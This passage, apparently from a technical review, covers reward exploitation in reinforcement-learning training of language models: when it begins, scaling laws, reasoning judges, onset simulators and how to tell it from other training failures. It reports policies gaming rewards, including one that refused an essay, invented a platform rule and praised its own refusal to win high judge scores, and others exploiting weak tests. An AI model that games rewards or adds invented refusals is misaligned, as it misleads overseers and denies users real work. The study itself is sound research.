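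Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped half the time, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the late reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. But on the medical questions, dropping as many as 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none.

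Nearly all of these comparisons rest on one run per setting, and the single exception shows that results can vary considerably between runs. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter policy twice on medical questions with half of the criteria dropped independently. The late reference scores were 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so one run showed a gain of 3 points and the other showed none. For the same policy, block dropout is ahead by 2.8 points in the published comparison, but behind by 1.1 if one uses the earlier run of each kind. The medical gains of 1 to 2 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy could therefore be due to chance. The gain of about 7 points on science is harder to attribute to chance.

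### Onsets across studies

The table collects dates from runs with different policies, rewards and rules. A dash marks a missing batch size.

| Study | Policy | Source of reward | Rollouts per step | Rule | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fixed classifier | 8,192 | Reward jumps and accuracy drops | about 120 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini with rubric | about 2,048 | Peak HealthBench score | 200 |
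| Same run | | | | Peak score from three judges | 250 |
| Yang and colleagues, medical | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini with rubric | about 1,024 | Peak score from stronger judge | about 240 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini with rubric | about 1,024 | Peak score from stronger judge | about 200 |
| Wang and colleagues, six runs | Qwen3-4B | 27B judge with rubric and planted bonus | – | Gap and prevalence thresholds | 68 to 478 |
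| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Incomplete tests | – | Peak pass rate on complete tests | about 100 |
| Same experiment | | | | 25% hacks at two evaluations | about 164 |

Two of the batch sizes are inferred. Yang and colleagues trained for 600 steps, about 1.3 passes over the data. For the 29,418 science prompts, that works out to 64 prompts per step, with 16 rollouts each. Mahmoud and colleagues list a batch of 8 on each of 16 processors. If those 8 are prompts, each step used 128, and five passes over their 12,519 medical prompts would take about 490 steps, which matches the length of the run.

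Measured in steps, Hong and colleagues' policy began exploiting its reward first, at step 120, followed by Mahmoud and colleagues' at step 200 and Yang and colleagues' medical policy at step 240. The order reverses when measured in rollouts, since Yang and colleagues' policy had written about 250,000 answers when exploitation began, Mahmoud and colleagues' about 410,000, and Hong and colleagues' nearly a million. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45, by which point the policy had written only about 1,400 answers, far fewer than Hong and colleagues' policy wrote in one step. That count is estimated from the whole run, which scored about 15,000 answers over 476 steps.

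The dates still aren't comparable after steps are converted to rollouts. Mahmoud and colleagues used a learning rate about four times that of Yang and colleagues, so the same number of rollouts could move Mahmoud and colleagues' policy further. The reward models also had different weaknesses, and the rules for dating onset identify different events. Averaging the last column would combine the date when a polite phrase spread with the date when a policy lost half of its mathematical ability. Deng and colleagues found that the onset varied substantially even between repeated runs with the same settings.

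## What brings exploitation forward or delays it

When exploitation begins varies between repeated runs, but it also depends on choices that a team makes before training. Much of the later work on these choices builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then trained policies against the proxies with PPO.

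### The scaling law for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1. For reinforcement learning, the curves fit

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given reward model. A larger $a$ means faster gains, and a larger $b$ means that they fade sooner. At the peak, the slope is zero:

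$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\ln d - b = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad d^* = e^{a/b-1} \quad\text{and}\quad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL of about 20. It returns to its starting value at $d = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, a KL of about 148.

The peak is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to a KL of 41 and raises the peak score from 1.8 to 2.2. The shape around the peak is the same for all values of $a$ and $b$. At $c$ times the peak distance, the policy scores $c(1-\ln c)$ times the peak score. Missing the peak by a moderate amount therefore loses little. Stopping at half the peak's KL keeps 95 per cent of the peak score, and going on to twice the peak's KL keeps 92 per cent.

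Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that holds in another run, $c$ is also a ratio of steps. Training for twice as long as it took to reach the peak would then leave 61 per cent of the gain, and 2.7 times as long would leave none. The formula can't describe the very start of a run, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite. It is also empirical, since Gao and colleagues chose it by trying several forms.

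The gold score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers that the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues think that $b$ mostly reflects errors of this kind. Random errors alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better in true quality, so raising the proxy score still improves the answers, by half as much as the score rises.

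### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed about the same, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, whereas 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

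Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory also implies that the KL a policy can safely use grows with $\ln M$.

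Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by choosing among or reweighting answers from a fixed model, not by training a policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than picking the best of $n$ answers did. A safe KL for selection is therefore a poor estimate of the safe KL for a training run.

Increasing the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Runs with different penalty coefficients followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their other settings.

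### Runs that follow other curves

Hong and colleagues' fixed-reward run doesn't seem to follow this law. Its accuracy fell suddenly around step 120, whereas the law predicts a broad peak and a gradual decline. A policy that discovers a reliable trick can change most of its answers within a few steps. Gao and colleagues expected something like this. They thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they advised against extrapolating the law to models that could.

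True quality can follow other curves even without a sudden discovery. If a reward model adds the same constant to every score, it is wrong about every answer but ranks them all correctly, and optimising it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives this example. It also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among sampled answers. With these methods, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors in the proxy. A team shouldn't assume that a rising reference score must eventually fall, or that a falling one has already peaked.

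### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

Raychev and colleagues studied generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdict as text. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare two stories. Some judges answered only A or B and learned by imitating correct verdicts. Others wrote out their reasoning first and learned through GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts. The 32-billion-parameter reference evaluator supplied the correct verdicts and later rated the policies.

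The policies trained with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). At each step, the policy writes two stories for every prompt and the judge picks the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right),$$

so the update makes the preferred story more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen reference model. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further before the loss levels off. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the program discards the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

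At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies trained with them were worse in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the peak rating of the policy trained with the answer-only judge minus that of the policy trained with the reasoning judge.

| Policy | Judge | Difference in peak rating | 95% interval |
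|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but they account only for uncertainty from sampling comparisons between stories. Each setting had one training run per judge, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown.

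The reasoning judges' policies also declined more after their peaks, by 130 points on average compared with 60. One example is the run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, where the policy's reference rating fell from a peak of 803 to 502 by step 460. At that step, a policy whose judge had received no special training was rated higher, at 542. Ten steps earlier, that policy was rated 414 and the declining one 577, so single ratings are clearly noisy. Still, both late ratings of the declining policy are more than 200 points below its peak.

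A judge can become less useful for training a policy even as its accuracy improves. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. They suggest that GRPO rewards the judge's final verdict, not the reasoning behind it, so the judge may learn reasoning that works on familiar stories but fails on the new ones the policy writes. They didn't test this explanation.

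The ranking might partly reflect the reference evaluator's biases, since the evaluator comes from the same model family as the judges and, like the winning judges, answers without reasoning. In the two settings covered by the follow-up test, the rating differences of 135 and 269 imply about 60 wins in 80 comparisons for the answer-only side, but a different judge gave it only 42. With the 4B judges alone, the reasoning side won 23 of 40. The rise and fall within each curve is therefore more convincing than the claim that answer-only judges lead to better stories.

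Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges to imitate the scores of a 120-billion-parameter gold judge, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The policies exploited every judge that didn't reason. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

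Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy and found that its high-scoring answers were not good. Asked for an essay on habits, it refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used the same strategy in the 100 or so examples they inspected. The reference judge still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy also scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard. The reference curve never turned down because the policy had learned to exploit the reference judge too.

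The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on whether their verdicts were correct. Liu and colleagues trained some judges that way too, and policies exploited them in the usual way, with the gold score falling. Only the judges that had first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning led to the high gold scores. Perhaps these judges also picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so tricks that worked on them worked on the gold judge too. On fixed examples, the two kinds of 4B judge had nearly equal agreement scores, 85.9 and 85.1.

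### Predicting onset before a run

Deng and colleagues tried to predict the onset of exploitation without running the training. They used deliberately flawed tests as the reward instead of a learned model. The policy writes programs for LeetCode problems and gets most of its reward for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. In most of the runs, the weaker check is a test function that the policy can write itself. Because the loophole is known, a script can label each rollout as correct, an exploit or neither. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits.

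They collected 325 runs with 33 recipes, a recipe being a combination of starting model, prompt order and training settings. From a few of these runs they built SimHack, a simulator that contains no language model. It stores three probabilities for each prompt, one per label. At each simulated step it picks the prompts that the recipe would use, draws labels for their rollouts at random, and gives each rollout an advantage as GRPO would. It then changes the log-odds of correct answers and exploits on every prompt, including those not in the batch. Leaving out a smoothing term, the change $\Delta$ since the start of training follows

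$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ scales with the learning rate, $A_t$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $b_t$ introduces new ones. The drawn labels determine $A_t$ and $b_t$ through weights that Deng and colleagues fitted to real runs. An exploit rewarded on one problem can therefore spread to others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onset steps.

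In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then used to predict the onset of exploitation for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. For comparison, the median from five real runs of the same recipe was off by 23.5 per cent when checked against five others. The second figure may be more useful to readers of training reports, because most reports have only one run, and even the median of five is a rough guide to when exploitation will begin in the next five.

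Both averages include a recipe with a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, on which neither method had any error. Runs that never reach the threshold get their last step as the onset date, so most likely these runs didn't reach it. That would mean the lower learning rate delayed exploitation beyond the end of training. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

SimHack was barely better than five real runs at predicting early onsets. Its loss when estimating the step by which a fifth of runs have gone wrong was 7.9 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the five real runs. A team that wants a safe length for one expensive run needs this estimate more than it needs the median.

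A starting model that exploited the loophole more often didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. More rollouts per prompt tended to bring onset forward. GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. If one answer in 200 is an exploit, a group of 16 has an 8 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 27 per cent chance. However, Deng and colleagues measure onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt includes four times as many answers as one with 16, so the earlier onset doesn't show that exploitation needs fewer answers in total.

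Prompt order had a large effect on when exploitation began. It began earlier when prompts went from easy problems to hard ones than with many other orders, possibly because few correct answers compete with the exploit once only hard problems remain. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new orders and tested them in real runs. Exploitation began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before that point was slightly higher.

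Some of these findings should carry over to learned rewards. GRPO amplifies a rare high-scoring answer regardless of what produced the score, and luck in finding one should also make repeated runs with a learned reward differ. The numbers probably won't carry over. The exploit in these experiments works completely or not at all, and the same exploit works on every problem. A reward model can score an answer slightly higher for a slightly warmer tone, so the policy can drift into exploitation gradually, without having to discover a distinct exploit. SimHack also needs a label for every rollout, and with a learned reward it may be unclear what to label.

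### Choices before a run

Using a stronger reward model is the best-supported way to delay exploitation. Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used very different models and training methods, and both found that larger reward models delayed overoptimisation or raised peak performance. In Raychev and colleagues' study, a 4B policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4B answer-only judge and 1,719 with a 14B one, so a judge larger than the policy can be worth the extra compute. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

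Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges by accuracy instead of size. Their weak judge agreed with the reference panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria, and their strong judge on 92 per cent. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and the share of new credits that the panel rejected climbed to 65 per cent. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, and the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. But the strong judge was much more expensive to run, and accuracy only imperfectly predicts how well a judge resists exploitation, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader and the reasoning judges show.

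Policy size has a less consistent effect. Gao and colleagues' 1.2B and 6B policies peaked at almost the same KL, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in exploitation with 7B, 14B and 32B policies. But with a 4B reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8B policy peaked around step 130 and their 4B policy around step 320. A large policy may therefore peak earlier than the small one on which a team tested its settings.

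Results on the KL coefficient look contradictory. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy without any penalty quickly learned to fool a 1.5B judge of mathematics answers with extra brackets and HTML tags, and a KL penalty prevented the worst of this. Liu and colleagues added a penalty too, and their policies still exploited judges that didn't reason. These findings fit together if the penalty mainly buys time, as Gao and colleagues concluded. Whether it appears to work then depends on whether the run ends before the delayed exploitation begins. (Hong and colleagues' coefficient was probably too low to test this either way.)

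Using a penalty to delay exploitation has drawbacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the penalty coefficient for a 1B summarisation policy and found that higher values kept the policy closer to the starting model but limited exploration. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the starting model's mix of real solutions and exploits. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had been making exploits rarer, but a coefficient of 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

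Raychev and colleagues got their best ratings with the smallest $\beta$ they tried, 0.002, but they ended that comparison at step 260, and their best answer-only policies in the main experiment peaked after step 400. The result may mostly reflect faster learning under a weaker constraint. Lambert writes in a textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, which is a stronger claim than Gao and colleagues' measurements support. There is reasonable evidence that a penalty delays exploitation, but little evidence that it raises the best quality a run can reach. A team that evaluates often and keeps its checkpoints can get much of the same protection by stopping early.

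The main evidence on how the number of rollouts and the order of prompts affect exploitation comes from Deng and colleagues' coding runs. They repeated the runs many times, which is rare in this field, but studied only one kind of loophole. Using fewer rollouts per prompt to delay exploitation would also make GRPO's baseline noisier, so it seems premature with a learned reward. Avoiding a strict easy-to-hard order has no drawback and is easier to justify.

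The number of different prompts may also matter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) repeated an AI-judge experiment with a random 20 per cent of the prompts and all other settings unchanged. The training reward rose faster, but accuracy on new prompts was worse. With the same batch size, each remaining prompt comes up five times as often, which gives the policy more chances to exploit the judge's errors on that prompt.

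## Telling reward exploitation from other training failures

Reward exploitation can lower accuracy, but so can software faults, lost exploration and truncated answers, sometimes while the reward rises. These problems need different fixes, so it helps to identify the cause before changing the reward model or stopping the run.

### The directions of reward and reference

Diagnosis can start by comparing two checkpoints to see whether the proxy reward and the reference measure rose or fell. Abahana classifies the four possible combinations. If both rose, the policy improved. If the reward rose and the reference fell, the policy exploited the reward model. If both fell, the optimisation itself failed. If the reward fell and the reference rose, the two are mismatched, and the reward model gives lower scores to answers that the reference measure rates as better.

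Abahana tried this on policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The policies answered 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, and Abahana compared each answer with the same policy's previous answer to that prompt. The most aggressive setting, PPO with no KL penalty for 1,200 steps, gave 256 comparisons. The table shows the 120 in which both scores changed. A Claude model's rating was the reference.

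| | Reference rose | Reference fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward rose** | 26 (improvement) | 37 (exploitation) |
| **Reward fell** | 30 (mismatch) | 27 (optimisation failure) |

The other 136 comparisons had no clear direction, presumably because the judge often gave both answers the same rating. The 37 cases of exploitation made up 14.45 per cent of all 256 comparisons, the highest share in any setting.

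That share is weak evidence that training was pushing the policy toward exploits, because about 34 comparisons would have fallen in the exploitation cell even if the reward and the rating had changed independently. The table does suggest that the reward model predicted the judge's ratings poorly. A team can measure the background rate by sampling two answers per prompt from one checkpoint and classifying those pairs in the same way. Only a share well above that rate suggests exploitation.

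Some individual cases are still convincing. In a related run, the policy first recommended H&R Block and TurboTax to someone who asked about tax software. Two hundred steps later, it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose, but one judge's rating fell from 6 out of 10 to 2, and the other's fell from 7 to 4.

### Averages and individual prompts

Suppose a policy's answers to 80 prompts improve by 0.5 points each, and its answers to 20 others get worse by 1.5 points each. The average score rises by 0.1 points, so the checkpoint looks slightly better even though a fifth of its answers are clearly worse.

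Abahana found that checkpoint averages hid exploitation in 3 of 12 settings, where the reward rose while the reference fell on individual prompts but never in the averages. Two of these settings had 12 and 19 such cases, and the third had only one. In the aggressive PPO run, the averages between steps 600 and 1,000 indicated a mismatch, but 12 of the 64 prompts showed the exploitation pattern.

Some of these hidden cases are probably noise too. Across all settings there were 127 cases of exploitation, and 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one. Scattering the cases at random would also give about 38 such prompts, so this count is weak support for Abahana's interpretation that failures concentrate on particular prompts. Prompt-level analysis is more convincing when the same prompts keep getting worse over several evaluations, or when the failures share a topic the team chose to examine beforehand.

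Changes in averages can be too small to have a meaningful direction. Abahana counted almost any non-zero change as a rise or fall. Treating changes below 0.1 as no change removes all four cases of exploitation in the checkpoint averages but leaves 105 of the 127 prompt-level cases. It is safer to leave a comparison unclassified unless both changes are at least twice their standard errors, and to compare checkpoints that are further apart if most comparisons fail that test.

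### Scoring the same answers with both measures

The reward curve normally comes from training rollouts, and the accuracy curve from answers to different prompts, often generated by a separate program. These curves can diverge simply because the policy behaves differently in the two settings. A team can rule this out by scoring its saved evaluation answers with the reward model.

If the reward model scores the later evaluation answers higher than the earlier ones and the reference measure scores them lower, either the policy is exploiting the reward model or the reference measure is faulty. If both score the later answers lower, the policy has become worse on the evaluation, and the rising training reward has another cause.

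Training reward can rise while evaluation accuracy falls if the two stages use different chat templates, a problem Verma describes. A chat template formats the prompt and marks where each speaker's turn begins. A sign of this mismatch is that no answers are badly formatted in training but many are in evaluation. Running some training prompts through the evaluation program distinguishes the mismatch from overfitting. An overfitted policy will still score well on those prompts, but a policy that fails because of the template won't.

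It also helps to know whether training created the failures or left them in place. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the answers that earned a higher proxy reward than the starting model's. In some settings, a trusted judge rejected a larger share of these answers than of all answers. For example, if the judge rejects 20 per cent of all answers but 35 per cent of those that gained reward, training is reinforcing bad answers. If it rejects only 10 per cent of the answers that gained reward, most of the failures probably come from the starting model.

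### A healthy run of 4,000 steps

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics for 4,380 steps with fixed settings. Each step used 256 problems with eight answers each. A rule-based verifier supplied the reward, and there was no KL penalty.

The mean reward climbed from about −0.6 to 0.4. If the verifier gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the share of right answers rose from about 20 to 70 per cent. On the training curve, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 28 to 58 per cent. The final results table lists 52.6 per cent, so 58 may be a high point on a noisy curve, but the improvement is large either way.

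Entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 without a lasting trend. Average response length fell from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 in the first 1,000 steps, then stayed there. Von Csefalvay recommends investigating any change in mean length of more than 30 per cent. The drop here would have met that threshold, although the policy was only learning to reach correct answers with less text.

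He and colleagues also tried two changes that seemed sensible. A penalty on very long answers lowered entropy to between 0.5 and 0.6, and accuracy levelled off at 50 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original recipe. Adding a more lenient verifier, meant to reject fewer correct answers, lowered the plateau to 45 per cent. The accuracy curves separated only after about 2,000 steps. Both altered runs still improved on the starting model, so finding the lost gains required a comparison with the original recipe. They apparently ran each version only once.

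The reward was rule-based, so these curves are an imperfect guide to a run with a reward model. They do show that reward and accuracy can rise together for thousands of steps.

### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

When entropy collapses, the policy stops generating new answers, so reward and accuracy tend to level off together. In the first version of Verma's search agent, a model that answers questions using a search tool, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. During reward exploitation, by contrast, the reward usually keeps rising until it nears its maximum.

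Low entropy doesn't rule out exploitation. Reading several rollouts for one prompt shows what the policy has settled on, and sampling many more answers shows whether it has lost an ability or just uses it less often. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that entropy collapse mainly made right answers rarer, while the range of problems the policy could solve in repeated attempts shrank much less.

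No single entropy threshold works for every run, so a run's own early values are a better baseline than a fixed cutoff. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. In the most stable version of the search agent, entropy drifted from 0.73 to about 0.64, which Verma considers healthy, while He and colleagues regard values of 0.5 to 0.6 as a collapse. If entropy has collapsed, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* suggests examining the clipping threshold, the number of updates made on each batch of rollouts, and the variety of the training data.

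Entropy can also rise until the outputs become incoherent. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents on household tasks in a text game and on simulated online shopping. Entropy fell while the agents learned the format for using tools, then rose sharply, fell and rose again. Their explanation is that an agent's right and wrong attempts have very similar internal representations, so an update that makes a wrong attempt less likely also makes right ones less likely. As probability spreads to other outputs, the attempts become more varied, and updates to wrong attempts affect right ones less. Training then recovers until the attempts grow similar again.

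During the eruptions, reward often stalled or fell, and the agents repeated sentences and chose product features that weren't on the web page. Repetition alone doesn't identify the cause, because Verma also lists it as a form of exploitation, but exploitative repetition holds reward steady or raises it. A single dip in reward during an eruption may not be a collapse, since entropy comes down again. But Li and colleagues found that bad behaviors could persist from one cycle to the next, and one Llama run ended with no successful attempts.

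Some teams add a bonus for high entropy to prevent collapse. If the bonus is too large, the policy can exploit it by producing noise, as happened in two versions of Verma's agent. Teams can see this only if they log the bonus separately from the rest of the reward.

### Groups with identical rewards

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens. If each answer to a prompt is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $g$ answers is all right or all wrong is

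$$p^g + (1-p)^g.$$

If each answer is independently right with probability $p$, the share of groups of eight in which the answers are all right or all wrong is under 1 per cent when $p = 0.5$, 43 per cent when $p = 0.9$ and 85 per cent when $p = 0.98$. It also reaches 50 per cent when $p$ falls to 0.083, because about half of the groups then contain no right answer.

The average reward of the tied groups helps to identify the cause. An average near 0 means the problems are too hard or the verifier is rejecting everything. An average near 1 looks like success, and *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that ties became most concentrated there after training. To check for exploitation, the team should regrade some of these perfect groups with the reference measure. If it confirms the answers, the prompts have become too easy for the policy, but if it rejects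 them, the policy is exploiting the reward on those prompts every time.

A reward model that outputs many decimal places rarely produces exact ties, so this signature appears mostly in runs with verifiers or with judges that give whole-number scores. For other reward models, the spread of raw scores within each group is more useful to track.

### Length, truncation and low KL

Truncation can lower accuracy even if the policy's reasoning is unchanged, because a cut-off answer may never reach its conclusion. Von Csefalvay recommends comparing the mean length of all answers with the mean length of those that finished, both of which are in Hugging Face's logs. With a limit of 256 tokens, if half the answers finish after an average of 150 tokens and the rest hit the limit, the two means are 203 and 150. A widening gap is a reason to check the share of truncated answers.

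The trend in the share of answers that hit the length limit matters more than its level at any one point in training. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of the answers hit a limit of 3,072 tokens at the start of training, but the share soon fell and stayed low. Answers can also become too short or too long. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened answers to almost nothing, while a version with a richer reward and no length penalty produced longer and longer answers.

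To separate truncation from other failures, a team can re-evaluate the same checkpoint with a much higher length limit. If accuracy recovers, the limit caused the drop. But the policy may still have been exploiting the reward, as the legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward* shows.

That run rewarded an 8-billion-parameter policy for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within the 256-token limit. Average response length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training. The prompt asked for the verdict on the last line, and responses increasingly lacked that line.

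On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent during training, and the share of answers with a readable verdict fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. Among the roughly 35 answers that still had a verdict, accuracy was 66 per cent, up from 56 per cent among such answers before training. On a smaller test set this accuracy fell, but only five answers there had a verdict. The policy may have kept what little ability it had and reached the length limit before giving a verdict, or it may have learned to avoid committing itself. Nobody has yet evaluated the trained policy with a higher limit to find out. In either case, the policy raised its proxy reward by giving worse answers, so truncation here was a result of exploitation.

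The KL divergence gave little warning.

| Step | KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Right answers fell from 42 at step 15 to 28 at step 45. That is a drop of about 2.2 standard errors if the errors at the two checkpoints are independent, so the early decline is likely but not certain. The much larger fall on 320 questions makes it more believable. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so accuracy well below 50 per cent already suggests that verdicts were missing.

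KL can stay this low because the log averages it over tokens. Suppose that at some point in an answer the starting model stops half the time, while the trained policy continues 99 per cent of the time. The KL at that token is 0.64, but over a 200-token answer it adds only 0.003 to the average. A small change in when the policy stops can therefore remove the verdict from many answers while KL stays close to zero. A low value doesn't show that the policy is safe, because it only means that token probabilities have changed little on average.

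In *Better Call Reward*, the correlation between proxy and true reward, calculated over a moving window of 128 answers, stayed near zero for most of the run. If the answers are independent, the standard error is about 0.09, so small dips below zero mean little. The correlation is more useful before training, when a team can score a few hundred of the starting model's answers with both measures. A value near zero at that stage is a sign that the reward has little connection with quality. Later values are harder to interpret because the correlation can also drop when nearly all answers become right and little variation remains.

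The same study calculates a "regret gap", the gain in proxy reward minus a rescaled gain in true reward. It sets the scale during the first 10 per cent of training, assuming that the two rewards still rise together. In this run, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent within that period, so the assumption failed before the measure was ready to use.

### Different probabilities in two engines

Most training systems use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to update the policy. The two should assign every token the same probability, but differences in rounding and the order of calculations can produce different probabilities. The trainer then updates a slightly different policy from the one that generated the rollouts.

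*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch by comparing vLLM, a widely used generation program, with VeXact, a program built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter policy improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.753 and validation reward reached 0.534.

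Both measures fell together, which suggests the cause was not exploitation. KL can miss this fault as well. In a GRPO experiment with a smaller policy, training reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the KL between the current policy and the one before the latest updates stayed almost flat. The trainer had recalculated the old probabilities itself, so the KL compared only the trainer's own probabilities and did not measure their disagreement with vLLM's.

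The direct check is to compare the log-probabilities that the generation program and the trainer give for the same tokens, using the same model, before any update. The log should include the largest difference as well as the average, because one badly mismatched token would barely affect the average over a long answer. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generation program and only 0.01 in the trainer, while other tokens in the same answer differed by around 0.001. The number of answers containing such a token rose along with entropy and gradient size, so this fault can also look like an entropy explosion.

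To confirm the cause, a team can resume training from a checkpoint saved before the decline, using matching programs, or leave the most mismatched tokens out of the updates. If the decline disappears, the reward model was probably not responsible.

### Faulty answer extractors

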